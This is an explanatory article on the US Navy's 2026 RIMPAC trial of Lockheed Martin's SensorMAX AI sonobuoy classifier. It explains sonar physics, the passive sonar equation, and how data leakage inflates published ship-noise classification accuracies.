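# The US Navy's 2026 test of an AI-powered submarine hunter

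## What the Navy tested, and how a helicopter hunts a submarine by sound

In July 2026 the US Navy flew two MH-60R helicopters off Hawaii with SensorMAX, software from the American defence company Lockheed Martin that uses artificial intelligence to interpret signals from sensors. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and send it back by radio, and the software helped the crews decide whether a sound came from a submarine. Operators on the ground could also retrain the software on a new sound during the flight, which Lockheed Martin says takes under five minutes.

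The flights were part of Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational naval exercise that the US Pacific Fleet hosts around the Hawaiian Islands. The 2026 exercise ran from 24 June to 31 July and brought together 30 nations, 30 surface ships, five submarines, more than 197 aircraft and more than 30,000 people, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *RIMPAC 2026 comes to a successful conclusion* (2026). Training at sea included anti-submarine warfare (ASW), which means finding, tracking and, on orders, attacking submarines.

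Almost everything public about the flights comes from the manufacturer. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced them on 5 August, which is why some accounts date the test to that month. The trade publication Naval Technology and the Military Times writer Michael Peck based their reports on the company's statements. Two later accounts rest on interviews with its staff. Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, drew on a 20 August briefing for the defence publisher Janes, and Laird (2026), in *Putting the Artisan's Brain in a Box*, spoke to two of the developers. The 3rd Fleet's own review of the exercise, published on 4 August, lists innovations ranging from metal printing aboard ship to an uncrewed vessel that delivered supplies into the well deck of an assault ship, but SensorMAX is not among them. The omission is no reason to doubt that the helicopters flew, but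 it leaves the company as the only public source on how the software performed.

The target seems to have been a real submarine. Lockheed Martin wrote only of "an undersea threat", but Richard Whitfield, the programme's principal systems engineer, told Fabey that an earlier trial had used a standard training target and that the Navy's sponsors then wanted to try the software "on the real thing". Whitfield did not give the vessel's name, type or speed. Those details matter because the distance at which a buoy can detect a submarine depends largely on how loud the submarine is.

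### Why crews search by sound

For the first decades of submarine warfare, aircraft hunted submarines mostly by eye. The diesel boats of both world wars had to surface often to recharge their batteries, and *The Evolution of the Sonobuoy* (Holler, 2014) reports that four out of five submarines that aircraft sighted in the First World War were on the surface. A nuclear submarine's reactor needs no air, so the submarine can stay underwater for months.

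Light and radar are little help in finding a submerged vessel because seawater absorbs both within a short distance, but low-pitched sound travels much farther. DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example*, from an educational website on ocean acoustics, describes an experiment that sent a 75-hertz signal (75 vibrations per second) from a seamount off California to a receiver near Hawaii, 3,000 km away. The water absorbed only about a quarter of the signal's energy on the way, though the sound was very faint when it arrived because it had spread out over so much ocean.

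Aircraft also carry other sensors, and Holler lists radar that can detect a periscope, laser ranging, wake detection and magnetic detectors. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that its subsidiary Sikorsky and the training company CAE would fit a new magnetic detector to American and Australian MH-60Rs. The detector senses the change that a large metal object makes in the Earth's magnetic field. That change fades quickly with distance, so the detector is most useful to a crew that already knows roughly where to fly. Holler judges that the sonobuoy has remained the most consistent and reliable way to search for submarines from the air.

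The MH-60R Seahawk, called Romeo after the last letter of its name, has been the US Navy's main anti-submarine helicopter since 2010. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported delivering the 350th to the Navy in January. The helicopter can fly from the deck of a destroyer. Besides sonobuoys, it carries a dipping sonar, which the crew lower into the sea on a cable while the helicopter hovers. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin selects Thales to supply ASW sonars* describes this as a low-frequency active sonar used to first detect submarines and then track them. The software tested at RIMPAC worked with the sonobuoys.

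### Laying the buoys

A crew usually starts with a rough position from another source. During the Cold War it often came from SOSUS, a network of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed, and patrol aircraft then searched the area with sonobuoys. Crews were already laying buoys in patterns in the Second World War. Holler writes that they would drop one buoy on the suspected position and four more about two miles out, flying a cloverleaf course that took about 13 minutes. The operator then tuned from one buoy to the next and compared how loud the propeller sounded on each.

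According to Laird, the MH-60R usually uses the DIFAR sonobuoy, a tube about 90 cm long and 13 cm across. Ultra Maritime's *AN/SSQ-53F DIFAR Sonobuoy* (2026), the maker's data sheet for the current version, gives a weight of 9.5 kg and a choice of 97 radio channels, which lets one aircraft receive many buoys without mixing them up. A parachute slows the buoy's fall. In the water, a float inflates and holds the radio transmitter at the surface, while the hydrophone sinks on its cable to a depth chosen by the crew. DOSITS's *Sonobuoys* puts the greatest depth at 305 m and the working life at up to eight hours, after which nobody collects the buoy. Waves jerk the float up and down, so the cable has an elastic section with a damping weight below it. Without these, the motion would create noise that drowns out faint low-frequency sounds.

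DIFAR is a form of passive sonar. It picks up the sounds a vessel makes and sends out no pulse, so, as U.S. Fleet Forces Command points out, it does not give away the searcher's position. Active sonar sends out a pulse, or ping, and times the echo. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo after four seconds means the target is 3 km away. A different sonobuoy, DICASS, pings on radio command from the aircraft, at one of four frequencies between 6.5 and 9.5 kilohertz, and its echoes give the target's range, bearing and movement. But the submarine's crew can also hear the ping, and the sound must still be detectable after travelling to the target and back. Lockheed Martin described the RIMPAC buoys as "underwater microphones", so the flights appear to have tested the software on passive listening.

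### What a directional buoy adds

An ordinary hydrophone responds equally to sound from every side, so it can reveal only that a submarine is somewhere near. A DIFAR (directional frequency analysis and recording) buoy also finds the direction of a sound, using four components that Holler describes: two directional sensors at right angles to each other, a compass, and an ordinary hydrophone.

If one sensor lies along the north–south line and the other along the east–west line, sound from due north drives only the first. Sound from 30 degrees east of north drives them in the ratio of the cosine of 30 degrees to its sine, about 0.87 to 0.50, and a processor can recover the angle from that ratio. A source in exactly the opposite direction would produce the same ratio, but comparing the two sensors with the ordinary hydrophone shows which direction is right. Because the buoy can turn in the water,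 the compass is needed to tie the result to magnetic north.

A bearing from one buoy gives only a line on the chart, so crews need a second buoy to find the submarine's position. If one buoy floats 2 km west of another, and the submarine lies exactly north-east of the western buoy and north-west of the eastern one, the two lines cross at the submarine, 1 km north of the midpoint between the buoys. An error of 5 degrees in one bearing would shift its line by about 120 metres at that distance. If the submarine is 10 km away, the same error shifts it by nearly 900 metres, so crews want their buoys close to the target and well spread around it.

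The Navy took a long time to get this to work. A directional buoy of the 1950s used a bar magnet to align its hydrophones with the Earth's magnetic field. The magnets were so strong that the aircraft's magnetic detector was useless until the crew had dropped all of these buoys. DIFAR went into production in 1969.

### From sound to picture

In 1942, operators worked entirely by ear, listening to one buoy at a time. In 1956, the Navy's patrol squadrons began using low-frequency analysis and recording (LOFAR), a technique from the SOSUS project. It let operators search lower frequencies, at and below the bottom of human hearing, and see the sound as a picture.

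The picture is a spectrogram, which shows how sound energy spreads over frequency and time. A processor takes a short slice of the signal, such as one second. A calculation called the Fourier transform separates the slice into its component frequencies, much as a prism separates light into colours, and gives the energy in each narrow band. These values form one row of the picture, with frequency running from left to right and brightness showing energy. The next second of sound supplies the next row, and the picture scrolls as rows accumulate. Operators call it a waterfall display. Fifty years ago the same information was printed on paper. *An introduction to the sonar equations with applications* (Coppens and Sanders, 1976), a Naval Postgraduate School course text, describes a recorder that burnt the paper electrically, leaving darker marks where the signal was stronger.

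A longer slice of sound can separate tones closer together, but it blurs anything that changes during it. One second can separate tones about 1 hertz apart, and ten seconds can separate tones a tenth of a hertz apart.

Machinery that runs at a constant speed vibrates at a constant frequency, so it puts energy into the same column of the picture row after row, forming a straight vertical line. Coppens and Sanders list the usual sources in a submarine as the main motors and reduction gears, and auxiliary equipment such as generators, pumps and air conditioners. The propeller adds more lines. If it has five blades and turns twice a second, a blade passes any fixed point on the hull ten times a second, and a line can appear at 10 hertz, often with fainter ones at 20 and 30. When the submarine speeds up, the propeller's lines move to the right while a generator's line stays where it was.

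Some of the noise has no definite pitch. Water rushing past the hull makes noise over a wide band of frequencies, and so does cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles at a fast-turning propeller. Both appear on the display as a general brightening, which may pulse in time with the blades when cavitation is the cause.

Lines can also bend, because a tone sounds higher while its source approaches and lower once it has passed. This is the Doppler effect, familiar from ambulance sirens. By a rule of thumb in Coppens and Sanders, a 500-hertz tone from a submarine that passes close by at 20 knots drops by about 7 hertz in total. The bend helps an operator estimate the submarine's speed and when it came closest to the buoy.

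Together, these features make up an acoustic signature, the pattern of tones and noise that identifies a vessel or its type. Holler gives the example of the first Soviet nuclear submarines, which could be recognised by the tones of their turbines, the rates of their propellers and the ratio between the two. The ratio is useful because it is set by the gearing, so it stays the same even when the submarine changes speed and the lines on the display move. Reading all this from a grainy display that also shows merchant ships and whales takes years to learn. Whitfield told Laird that the SensorMAX project began out of concern that the Navy's most experienced readers of these displays, who trained in the Cold War, are retiring.

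### Where SensorMAX enters the hunt

Hunting a submarine involves four tasks. The first is detection, which means deciding whether a source is present. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Introduction to passive underwater detection* treats this as a yes-or-no choice for a given direction. Classification means deciding whether the source is, for example, a trawler, a whale or a submarine, and perhaps which type of submarine. Localisation means fixing the source's position by crossing bearings or sending a ping. Tracking joins successive positions into a course and speed, so that the crew can lay the next buoys ahead of the submarine or aim a torpedo.

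Holler recounts an attack in June 1944 that went through most of these steps. An aircraft from the American escort carrier *Bogue* caught the Japanese submarine I-52 on the surface at night, and I-52 dived. The crew dropped five buoys, worked out the submarine's position from how loud it was on each, and released a homing torpedo. Classification took no effort, because Allied codebreakers had been following the voyage for weeks and the crew had just watched the submarine dive. A modern crew may have to decide from sound alone whether a faint line on a waterfall display comes from a submarine's pump or a freighter's generator.

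SensorMAX processes the buoys' signals once they reach the helicopter. Lockheed Martin described its role at RIMPAC as monitoring the sonobuoy data continuously and "assisting the crew with target identification", which is mainly classification. It probably helps with detection too, since a program that processes every feed continuously can flag a line before an operator looks at that part of the display, and Whitfield told Fabey that an earlier trial had saved time in the initial detection phase. Lockheed Martin's product page, *SensorMAX*, lists separate toolkits called Detect, Associate, Segment, Filter and Classify, but the company did not specify in its announcement which of them flew.

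Localisation relies on a bearing, which comes from the buoy's directional sensors and the geometry of the pattern. The company never says in its descriptions of the flights that SensorMAX computes this bearing. The software also doesn't decide what happens next. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* describes it as an aid to aircrews who have more sensor data than they can easily get through, not a replacement for operators.

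### The passive sonar equation

No operator and no software can classify a sound that never rises above the noise at the buoy. Whether it does is a matter of bookkeeping, and acousticians keep the books with the passive sonar equation:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

Every term is in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit that turns multiplication into addition. An increase of 20 dB means ten times the sound pressure, and an increase of 6 dB means about twice. For underwater sound, 0 dB is a pressure of one micropascal.

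| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | Strength of the submarine's sound at a standard distance of 1 m | 130 dB |
| Transmission loss | How much the sound weakens between submarine and buoy | to find |
| Noise level | Background sound in the frequency band under analysis | 65 dB |
| Array gain | Improvement from a receiver that favours the submarine's direction over others | 0 dB |
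| Detection threshold | Margin over the noise that detection requires, for a chosen chance of success and a chosen rate of false alarms | 5 dB |
| Signal excess | What remains; zero or more means that the sound meets the chosen standard | 0 dB at the greatest range |

The values here are invented and round. A submarine emits a tone of 130 dB, the noise is 65 dB, and the detection threshold is 5 dB. The buoy has a single plain hydrophone, so its array gain is 0 dB. The sound can lose 130 − 65 + 0 − 5 = 60 dB on its way to the buoy and still be just detectable.

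The simplest way to convert that loss into a distance is to assume spherical spreading. Sound that travels outwards equally in all directions spreads over an ever larger sphere, and its pressure is inversely proportional to distance. In decibels, the loss is 20 log *r*, where *r* is the range in metres and the logarithm is to base 10. A loss of 60 decibels therefore corresponds to a range of 1,000 metres.

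If the receiver improves by 6 dB, the allowable loss rises to 66 dB and the range doubles to about 2,000 metres. If the submarine is 10 dB quieter instead, the allowable loss falls to 50 dB and the range to about 316 metres. Because a buoy covers a circle, that shorter range reduces the area it covers to a tenth of the original, and the crew would need about ten times as many buoys to search the same stretch of sea.

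Real submarines vary by more than that, and a captain can change the source level by changing speed. Coppens and Sanders give typical figures for a conventional submarine of their day, running on its electric motor at periscope depth. Around 1,000 hertz, it put out 120 dB in each 1-hertz band at 4 knots and 135 dB at 10 knots. Under spherical spreading, the extra 15 dB multiplies the detection range by more than five. Designers can permanently lower the source level by mounting machinery on flexible supports and fitting large, slow propellers, and Holler describes a steep drop in the noise of Soviet submarines once their builders adopted these methods. The identity and speed of the RIMPAC target would be worth knowing, because a quiet boat at 4 knots is much harder to detect than a noisy one at 10 knots.

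According to the US Navy training text *Passive Sonar Equation*, the noise term includes noise from distant shipping, waves, rain, ice, marine life and the sonar equipment itself. A steady tone keeps all its energy in a very narrow band, whereas background noise is spread across every band, so a narrower filter keeps the tone and removes most of the noise. Coppens and Sanders calculate the benefit for a loud 500-hertz tone from a submarine 40 km away. With a filter 100 hertz wide, the receiver needs six seconds of sound for an even chance of detecting the tone. It needs less than half a second with a filter 7 hertz wide, which is just enough to allow for the Doppler shift of a 20-knot submarine. Each fine column of a spectrogram acts as one of these narrow filters.

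A single small hydrophone has zero array gain, but a buoy can carry several. Holler reports a gain of 10 to 15 dB for VLAD, a Cold War sonobuoy with a vertical string of hydrophones that made it less sensitive to shipping noise, which arrives horizontally. Assuming spherical spreading, that gain increases the detection range to three to five and a half times what it would be with a single hydrophone.

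An operator or a program makes a difference at the detection threshold. Sonar processing declares a detection whenever the energy in a band passes this level. A low threshold lets the system catch faint submarines, but random peaks in the noise also pass it and cause false alarms. Coppens and Sanders show that ten filters, checked once a second with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, produce one every ten seconds on average. A waterfall display has far more than ten columns, so at the same error rate it would produce false alarms more often.

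A skilled operator does better than a simple energy test because they can see a line that persists through many rows, even when it is too faint to stand out in any single row. Software that recognises patterns could do the same, which would lower the threshold in the equation. Lockheed Martin gave no decibel figure for SensorMAX in its announcement, and Whitfield's remarks to Fabey were about time. If the software let a crew recognise a signal 6 dB fainter without more false alarms, the range in the example above would double. If it only helped them recognise the same signal sooner, the range would not change.

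### What the simple rule leaves out

Spherical spreading would be exact in an ocean with no surface or bottom and the same temperature throughout. In a real ocean, the speed of sound varies with temperature, salt content and pressure, and sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. Wind and waves often mix the top of the sea into a layer of even temperature, perhaps 100 metres deep. Sound from a submarine in that layer can curve up to the surface, reflect, and curve up again, so much of it stays in the layer. This trapped sound spreads only sideways, so it weakens more slowly.

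Directional gain can greatly increase detection range. In another of Coppens and Sanders' exercises, a submarine at periscope depth moves at 4 knots in a layer 100 metres deep, and a hydrophone system in the same layer searches for it at 1,000 hertz. The range is 800 metres with no directional gain and 17 km with 20 dB of gain. Spherical spreading alone would have given about 8 km in the second case, and the layer accounts for the rest.

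The same layer can hide a submarine. If the submarine is in the layer and the hydrophone is below it, or vice versa, the bending leaves a shadow zone that little sound reaches directly. Ray-tracing does not always predict these quiet regions correctly. Coppens and Sanders reproduce measurements from 1965 that found a good deal of 530-hertz sound where ray-tracing had predicted silence. Crews therefore need to choose the hydrophone's depth carefully, and the DIFAR buoy lets them do so.

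Sound also reaches a buoy by bouncing off the seabed, and the loss depends on what the seabed is made of. In one set of high-frequency figures, sound that hits the bottom at a shallow angle loses 16 dB off mud and 4 dB off stones. In deep water, sound that heads down at a shallow angle can bend back up before it reaches the bottom and focus near the surface far away, in what acousticians call a convergence zone. Coppens and Sanders put the first such zone in the North Pacific at 43 to 63 km, farther out where the surface is warmer. A submarine there may be easier to detect than one at half the distance. The rule also ignores absorption, which is about 0.06 dB per kilometre at 1,000 hertz and negligible over the ranges in the example. Absorption grows with frequency, which is another reason to listen for submarines at low frequencies.

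These effects vary with frequency, which complicates recognition as well as detection. By Coppens and Sanders' rough rule, a layer 100 metres deep traps sound above about 200 hertz and lets lower frequencies leak out. A buoy some distance away in the layer may therefore receive a submarine's 300-hertz line clearly but miss the 50-hertz line that would have stood out at close range. The balance may change by the next morning if a calm night has left the layer shallower. A computer meant to recognise a submarine by its pattern of lines has to account for how the water between the submarine and the buoy changes that pattern.

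## How the software recognises a sound, and how accurate such classifiers are

For decades, engineers chose which clues a program would use to recognise a vessel. The program measured the frequencies of the steady lines, or the rate at which a propeller made the noise pulse, and compared the results with those of known vessels. But according to *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), weak lines are hard to measure under noise, and clues chosen for one group of vessels adapt poorly to unfamiliar ones. Most researchers have since moved to neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the calculation gives the right answers on a set of examples, and this process also determines which clues the network uses. SensorMAX appears to use a neural network.

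### What Lockheed Martin has disclosed

SensorMAX uses what Lockheed Martin calls its Spectral Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data, and smaller models then reuse its output for particular tasks. The company compares its model with the language models behind chatbots, except that it is meant to interpret the patterns of energy in a spectrogram instead of text. It is supposed to work with acoustic, electromagnetic and even gravitational sensors.

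The smaller models are classifiers, which assign a stretch of signal to one of several labels. According to the company, each is smaller than a megabyte, and users can train one in minutes on consumer-grade graphics cards, without a data centre. The product also has a common core and the five toolkits, but the company does not explain what the toolkits do. Detect and Classify presumably match the tasks of those names in a submarine hunt. In ordinary signal processing, segmenting means marking where a sound starts and stops, and filtering means removing unwanted parts of the signal. Associating would mean linking sounds from different buoys or moments to one source. Lockheed Martin may use these words differently.

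According to Laird, Whitfield compares a conventional model to a bloodhound raised from birth to chase one thing, so a new target calls for a new dog. With SensorMAX, the crew's existing dog learns another scent. The developers first built the model for helicopter sonobuoys and later extended it to other sensors.

The company has not published the network's type or size, the recordings used to train it, the list of labels or any accuracy figure. The public statements most likely mean that a large, fixed model turns sound into a list of features, and a small classifier, the only part users retrain, turns those features into a label. Researchers outside the company have built and tested systems of this design, and their results show how it works and roughly how well.

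### From sound to label

A five-second clip of underwater sound recorded at 16,000 samples per second contains 80,000 numbers. The software first computes a spectrogram from them. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026), Soti, Sone and colleagues used one with 128 frequency bands and 60,800 values in total.

The second step shrinks the picture to a short list of features. Soti and colleagues tried a very simple method that kept only the average energy in each band over the clip and how much it varied, which gives 256 numbers. A steady pump raises the average in its band with little variation, while pulsing propeller noise raises both the average and the variation. Their classifier did slightly better with the 256 numbers than with all 60,800 in the full picture, probably because so much of that detail has nothing to do with the type of ship.

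A foundation model replaces such hand-made summaries with features it has learnt. It can learn them without labelled sounds, which matters because recordings made at sea are plentiful but few are labelled. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, hid 80 per cent of the patches of each spectrogram and trained a network to predict the features computed by a slowly updated copy of itself. To predict them well, the network has to learn regularities, such as that a line in one row usually continues in the next. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting missing words in text, and Lockheed Martin's comparison probably refers to something like this.

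Another method trains a network on altered copies of a clip instead of hidden patches. In *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025) took unlabelled recordings from one hydrophone near Vancouver and made two altered versions of each two-second clip, for instance by adding noise to one and removing the high frequencies from the other. They trained a network to give both versions nearly the same features. A network could do this by giving every clip identical features, so the training also rewards features that vary from clip to clip and do not duplicate one another. When the researchers gave too little weight to avoiding duplication, a classifier using the features scored 24 per cent on four types of ship, no better than guessing. With better weighting, it scored about 55 per cent on a test in which nearly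 60 per cent of the samples came from ships that were not in its training data.

The last step is usually a single layer of arithmetic. Many audio models describe a clip with 768 numbers. For each label, the final layer holds 768 weights and one constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant, which gives a score:

score for a label = (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight 768 × feature 768) + constant

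A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If "submarine", "freighter" and "whale" score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the probabilities are 66, 24 and 10 per cent.

These probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so a classifier with only three labels will divide the total among them even when the sound comes from something else, such as an underwater drill. Answers with a 90 per cent score also aren't necessarily right nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores can be badly calibrated and don't show the operator which lines on the display led to the answer.

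### Freezing the large model or retraining all of it

Engineers can adapt a large model to ship sounds either by freezing all but the final layer and training only that layer, or by fine-tuning the model, which adjusts every parameter using the new examples.

*Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest public test of the first approach. The researchers froze 16 models already trained on speech, birdsong, meerkats, whales, reefs or general sound, and fitted a final layer to each. The recordings came from two public collections that most researchers in the field use. DeepShip has about 47 hours of sound from 265 vessels near Vancouver, divided into cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. ShipsEar, recorded on Spain's Atlantic coast, is far smaller and has four groups of vessels plus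 background noise.

On DeepShip, a frozen model trained on the soundtracks of YouTube videos did best, labelling 65.4 per cent of clips correctly. On ShipsEar, the best was a model trained on English speech, with 78.0 per cent. A plain classifier using averaged spectrograms scored 56.4 and 48.6 per cent respectively. Training on marine sound was not in itself an advantage, since a model trained to recognise whale calls did worse than the plain classifier on DeepShip and barely better on ShipsEar. Cao and colleagues found something similar when they trained one network design on 5,000 hours of general audio, on 3,905 hours of ocean recordings, and on both. With the network frozen, all three versions scored between 61 and 63 per cent on DeepShip. On ShipsEar, the version trained on both reached 76 per cent, against 70 for general audio alone and 62 for ocean sound alone. A broadly trained model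 could therefore plausibly work for sonar, although these experiments used only sound.

*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026), by Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University, takes the opposite approach. They started with a 234-million-parameter speech-recognition model trained on 300,000 hours of speech in many languages. They removed the part that writes out words, averaged the remaining features over time, added one linear layer and softmax, then fine-tuned the whole model on ship noise. They report 99.3 per cent accuracy on DeepShip and 99.1 per cent on ShipsEar.

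Those figures are more than 20 points above the best frozen model on either collection, but the two groups divided their recordings into training and test material differently. Cao and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they tested one model both frozen and fine-tuned, and never split a ship's recordings between training and test material. The model scored 61.8 per cent on DeepShip when frozen and 65.6 per cent when fine-tuned. The comparison is still loose, because the frozen version had a harder test, with recordings made later than its training material, and the fine-tuned scores varied by about six points between runs. Fine-tuning seems to improve accuracy modestly.

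It costs a great deal in file size. Parameters commonly take four bytes each, so the arithmetic is short:

| What the file contains | Parameters | Size at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| A final layer for 768 features and 4 labels | 3,076 | 0.012 MB |
| The complete small network of Soti and colleagues | 157,000 | 0.63 MB |
| The fine-tuned speech model of Huang and colleagues | 234,000,000 | 936 MB |

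Lockheed Martin's figure of under a megabyte for a SensorMAX classifier therefore rules out a fully fine-tuned copy of anything like the speech model. The classifier could easily be a final layer, since a megabyte has room for about 325 labels at 768 features each. It could also be a complete small network like the one Soti and colleagues built, or it could use low-rank adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues describe, where engineers freeze the large model and store a compact set of corrections to it. Whitfield's remarks about adapting an existing dog fit best with the designs that keep a shared large model. The helicopter would carry that model permanently and receive Lockheed Martin's "small update packet" by radio.

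A large model can process the sound from every buoy quickly. The 2025 network from Hummel and colleagues had about 101 million parameters and processed two seconds of sound in 5.3 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, processing eight buoys one after another, the most the SensorMAX display can handle at once, would take about 42 milliseconds. A helicopter's computer is presumably slower, but it could take nearly 50 times as long and still finish before the next two seconds of sound arrived.

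### How the same ship ends up on both sides of a test

A ten-minute recording of a tanker makes 120 five-second clips. If a researcher shuffles all the clips in a dataset and sets aside a tenth for testing, about 12 of the 120 end up in the test set. Almost every one of those has a neighbouring clip in the training set, with the same tanker at the same speed and distance, under the same waves. A model can then score well by matching clips from the same recording, even if it has learnt very little about tankers. Machine-learning researchers use the term "data leakage" for this kind of overlap between training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is.

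With underwater recordings, a model can easily learn to recognise the individual recording instead of the type of ship. In their 2026 comparison, Hummel and colleagues grouped clips by the similarity of their features and measured how well the groups matched the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the YouTube-trained model on DeepShip, the match was 0.13 for ship type and 0.62 for the individual recording, so the features mostly reflected the recording. The final layer could still identify the ship type from them. When the researchers shuffled the labels between recordings and retrained that layer, accuracy on DeepShip fell to 22.9 per cent, about the level of guessing. On ShipsEar it fell only to 44.6 per cent, but that test used just 21 recordings.

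*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measures how much leakage adds to a classifier's score. The researchers work at the American software company Kitware, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their collection has 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels, recorded near Vancouver between 2016 and 2023 by two hydrophones about 100 metres down. They identified each ship from its Automatic Identification System (AIS) radio broadcasts, which give its identity, type and position. Their rules for a fair test are to keep all recordings of one ship together in either the training data or the test data, to do the same with all background noise from one day, and to publish the split so that others can use it.

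Applying these rules to older collections lowered the scores by 10 to 48 percentage points. The drop was smallest on DeepShip and largest on VTUAD, a collection of one-second pieces that its publishers seem to have shuffled at random. One version of the model fell from 82.1 to 34.5 per cent on VTUAD's five classes, where guessing would score 20 per cent. On the researchers' own collection, the best model scored 66.5 per cent without leakage and 82.6 per cent with it.

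The classes in that test were cargo, passenger, tanker, tug and background. The model recognised background fairly easily, and without that class its accuracy falls to 61.7 per cent. It confused cargo ships and tankers most often, which is unsurprising because both are large merchant vessels and may have similar machinery.

Hashemi and colleagues also found that adding recordings of new ships helps much more than adding hours of ships already in the training data. Each doubling of the number of ships, with the hours fixed, added 2.4 to 2.6 points, while each doubling of the hours, with the ships fixed, added 0.8 to 1.3. At the better rate, a gain of ten points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many ships.

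In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a second model to predict, from the ship's particulars alone, whether the first model would label a clip correctly. Always answering "correct" would be right 61.7 per cent of the time. Adding the distance to the hydrophone made almost no difference, at least within the 2 km they allowed, but adding the ship's identity raised the figure to about 77 per cent. Some ships are therefore consistently harder to classify than others. If the same is true of submarines, software with a respectable average accuracy could still get one boat wrong nearly every time.

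### Two 99 per cent results

Soti and colleagues, at Western Sydney University, reached an F1 score of 0.99 on ShipsEar with a small network. F1 combines the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of that label's true cases that it finds. The researchers averaged the score over the classes, so good results on a common type of ship can't hide failure on a rare one. They questioned the result themselves. They had received ShipsEar already cut into clips and divided for testing, and couldn't trace which clips came from which recording.

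So they turned to DeepShip, where they could keep each recording whole, and the score fell to 0.72. A network with 71 times as many parameters did slightly worse on the data they used to compare designs. They also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95 per cent on DeepShip with a standard network called ResNet18, following the description as closely as they could. Their copy correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of its training clips but only 62 per cent of the held-out ones, the pattern expected of a model that has memorised its examples. They don't claim to know why their result was lower, because the original publication left out some details of the method.

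Even 0.72 probably overstates the network's performance. DeepShip has 609 usable recordings of only 265 vessels, so the same ship can be in both the training and test data even if no recording is split between them. Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap. Their model's F1 score was 0.70, close to the Australian result, when they divided DeepShip by recording, but fell to 0.56 when they divided it by ship.

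Huang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent on the same collection should be compared with these numbers. They report cutting the recordings into five-second clips and splitting them in the standard 8:1:1 ratio for training, validation (checking progress during training) and testing. They do not mention keeping all the clips from one ship or recording in the same set, and their clip counts suggest that they didn't. The 7,621 cargo clips are split into 6,097, 762 and 762, and the validation and test sets are exactly equal in size in every DeepShip class. This would rarely happen if whole recordings of different lengths were assigned to each set. Soti and colleagues, who did keep recordings whole, had 3,266 validation clips and 3,457 test clips.

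Another sign is that all the other models also did well in the same test. Huang and colleagues report 95.9 per cent for ResNet18, the design that reached only 62 per cent on held-out recordings in Sydney.

| What the division of DeepShip keeps apart | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only, to judge by the counts | Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned speech model | 99.3% |
| Recordings | Soti and colleagues, small network | F1 of 0.72 |
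| Recordings | Hashemi and colleagues | 71.0%, F1 of 0.70 |
| Ships | Hashemi and colleagues, same model | 58.8%, F1 of 0.56 |
| Ships | Cao and colleagues, best fine-tuned model with extra recordings | 69.4% |

Only the two rows from Hashemi and colleagues isolate the effect of how the data were divided, because the other rows use different models. Still, no result in the table reaches 70 per cent on four ship types when the training and test recordings come from different ships.

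Huang and colleagues did run one test in which leakage could not have raised the score. They trained their model on DeepShip and tested it on passenger ships from ShipsEar, which were different vessels recorded in a different sea. It labelled 80.3 per cent of the five-second clips and 96.7 per cent of the full recordings (29 out of 30) correctly. Three ResNet networks without the speech training got between 53 and 70 per cent of the full recordings right. This is decent evidence that what a model learns from speech can carry over to ships.

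But the test used only one class, so a model that labelled every sound "passenger" would have scored 100 per cent. The experiment did not measure how often this model would mislabel a trawler as "passenger". A submarine hunter must be tested for such false alarms as well as for missed submarines, because a classifier that labels every sound a submarine will never miss one.

The jump from 80 to 97 per cent suggests that listening for longer improves accuracy. Soti and colleagues saw the same effect in a different test, where combining all the clips of a recording raised the average F1 score from 0.62 to 0.70. A helicopter crew can follow a contact for many minutes, so accuracy on isolated five-second clips may understate what a system can do in practice.

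### Recognising one particular vessel

Navies also want to know which vessel they are hearing. Cao and colleagues trained a model on 50 known ships and tested it on short clips, using recordings of each ship from separate voyages. The model identified the right ship 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. The right ship was among its top five predictions in nearly 70 per cent of cases.

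That task assumes that every sound fits one of the listed labels. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, dropped this assumption and used a method closer to face recognition. The system stores the features of each recorded vessel passage and compares new sounds with them. If even the most similar entry is not similar enough, the system returns "unknown". Adding a vessel means storing one more list of features, without retraining. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot return "unknown" unless its makers include a label for everything else. Lockheed Martin describes operators labelling a new sound and retraining the software, which sounds more like adding to a list of labels, but the company has not explained how the software treats a sound that fits none of them.

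Tyagi tested the system on recordings from Brazilian waters of 40 ships that were not in its training data, always comparing one passage of a ship with a different passage. The system ranked the right ship first 25 per cent of the time. An automated version of the traditional method, which matches the steady lines in the spectrum, scored 26 per cent, and a combination of the two scored 35 per cent. Tyagi concludes that such a system could give an analyst a shortlist but should not be trusted to name a vessel. Tyagi also measured leakage in another way. The archive listed some single passages under several recording numbers, and removing the duplicates lowered the apparent success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. Tyagi has applied for a patent on parts of the method, which would, if anything, have been a reason to favour the higher figure.

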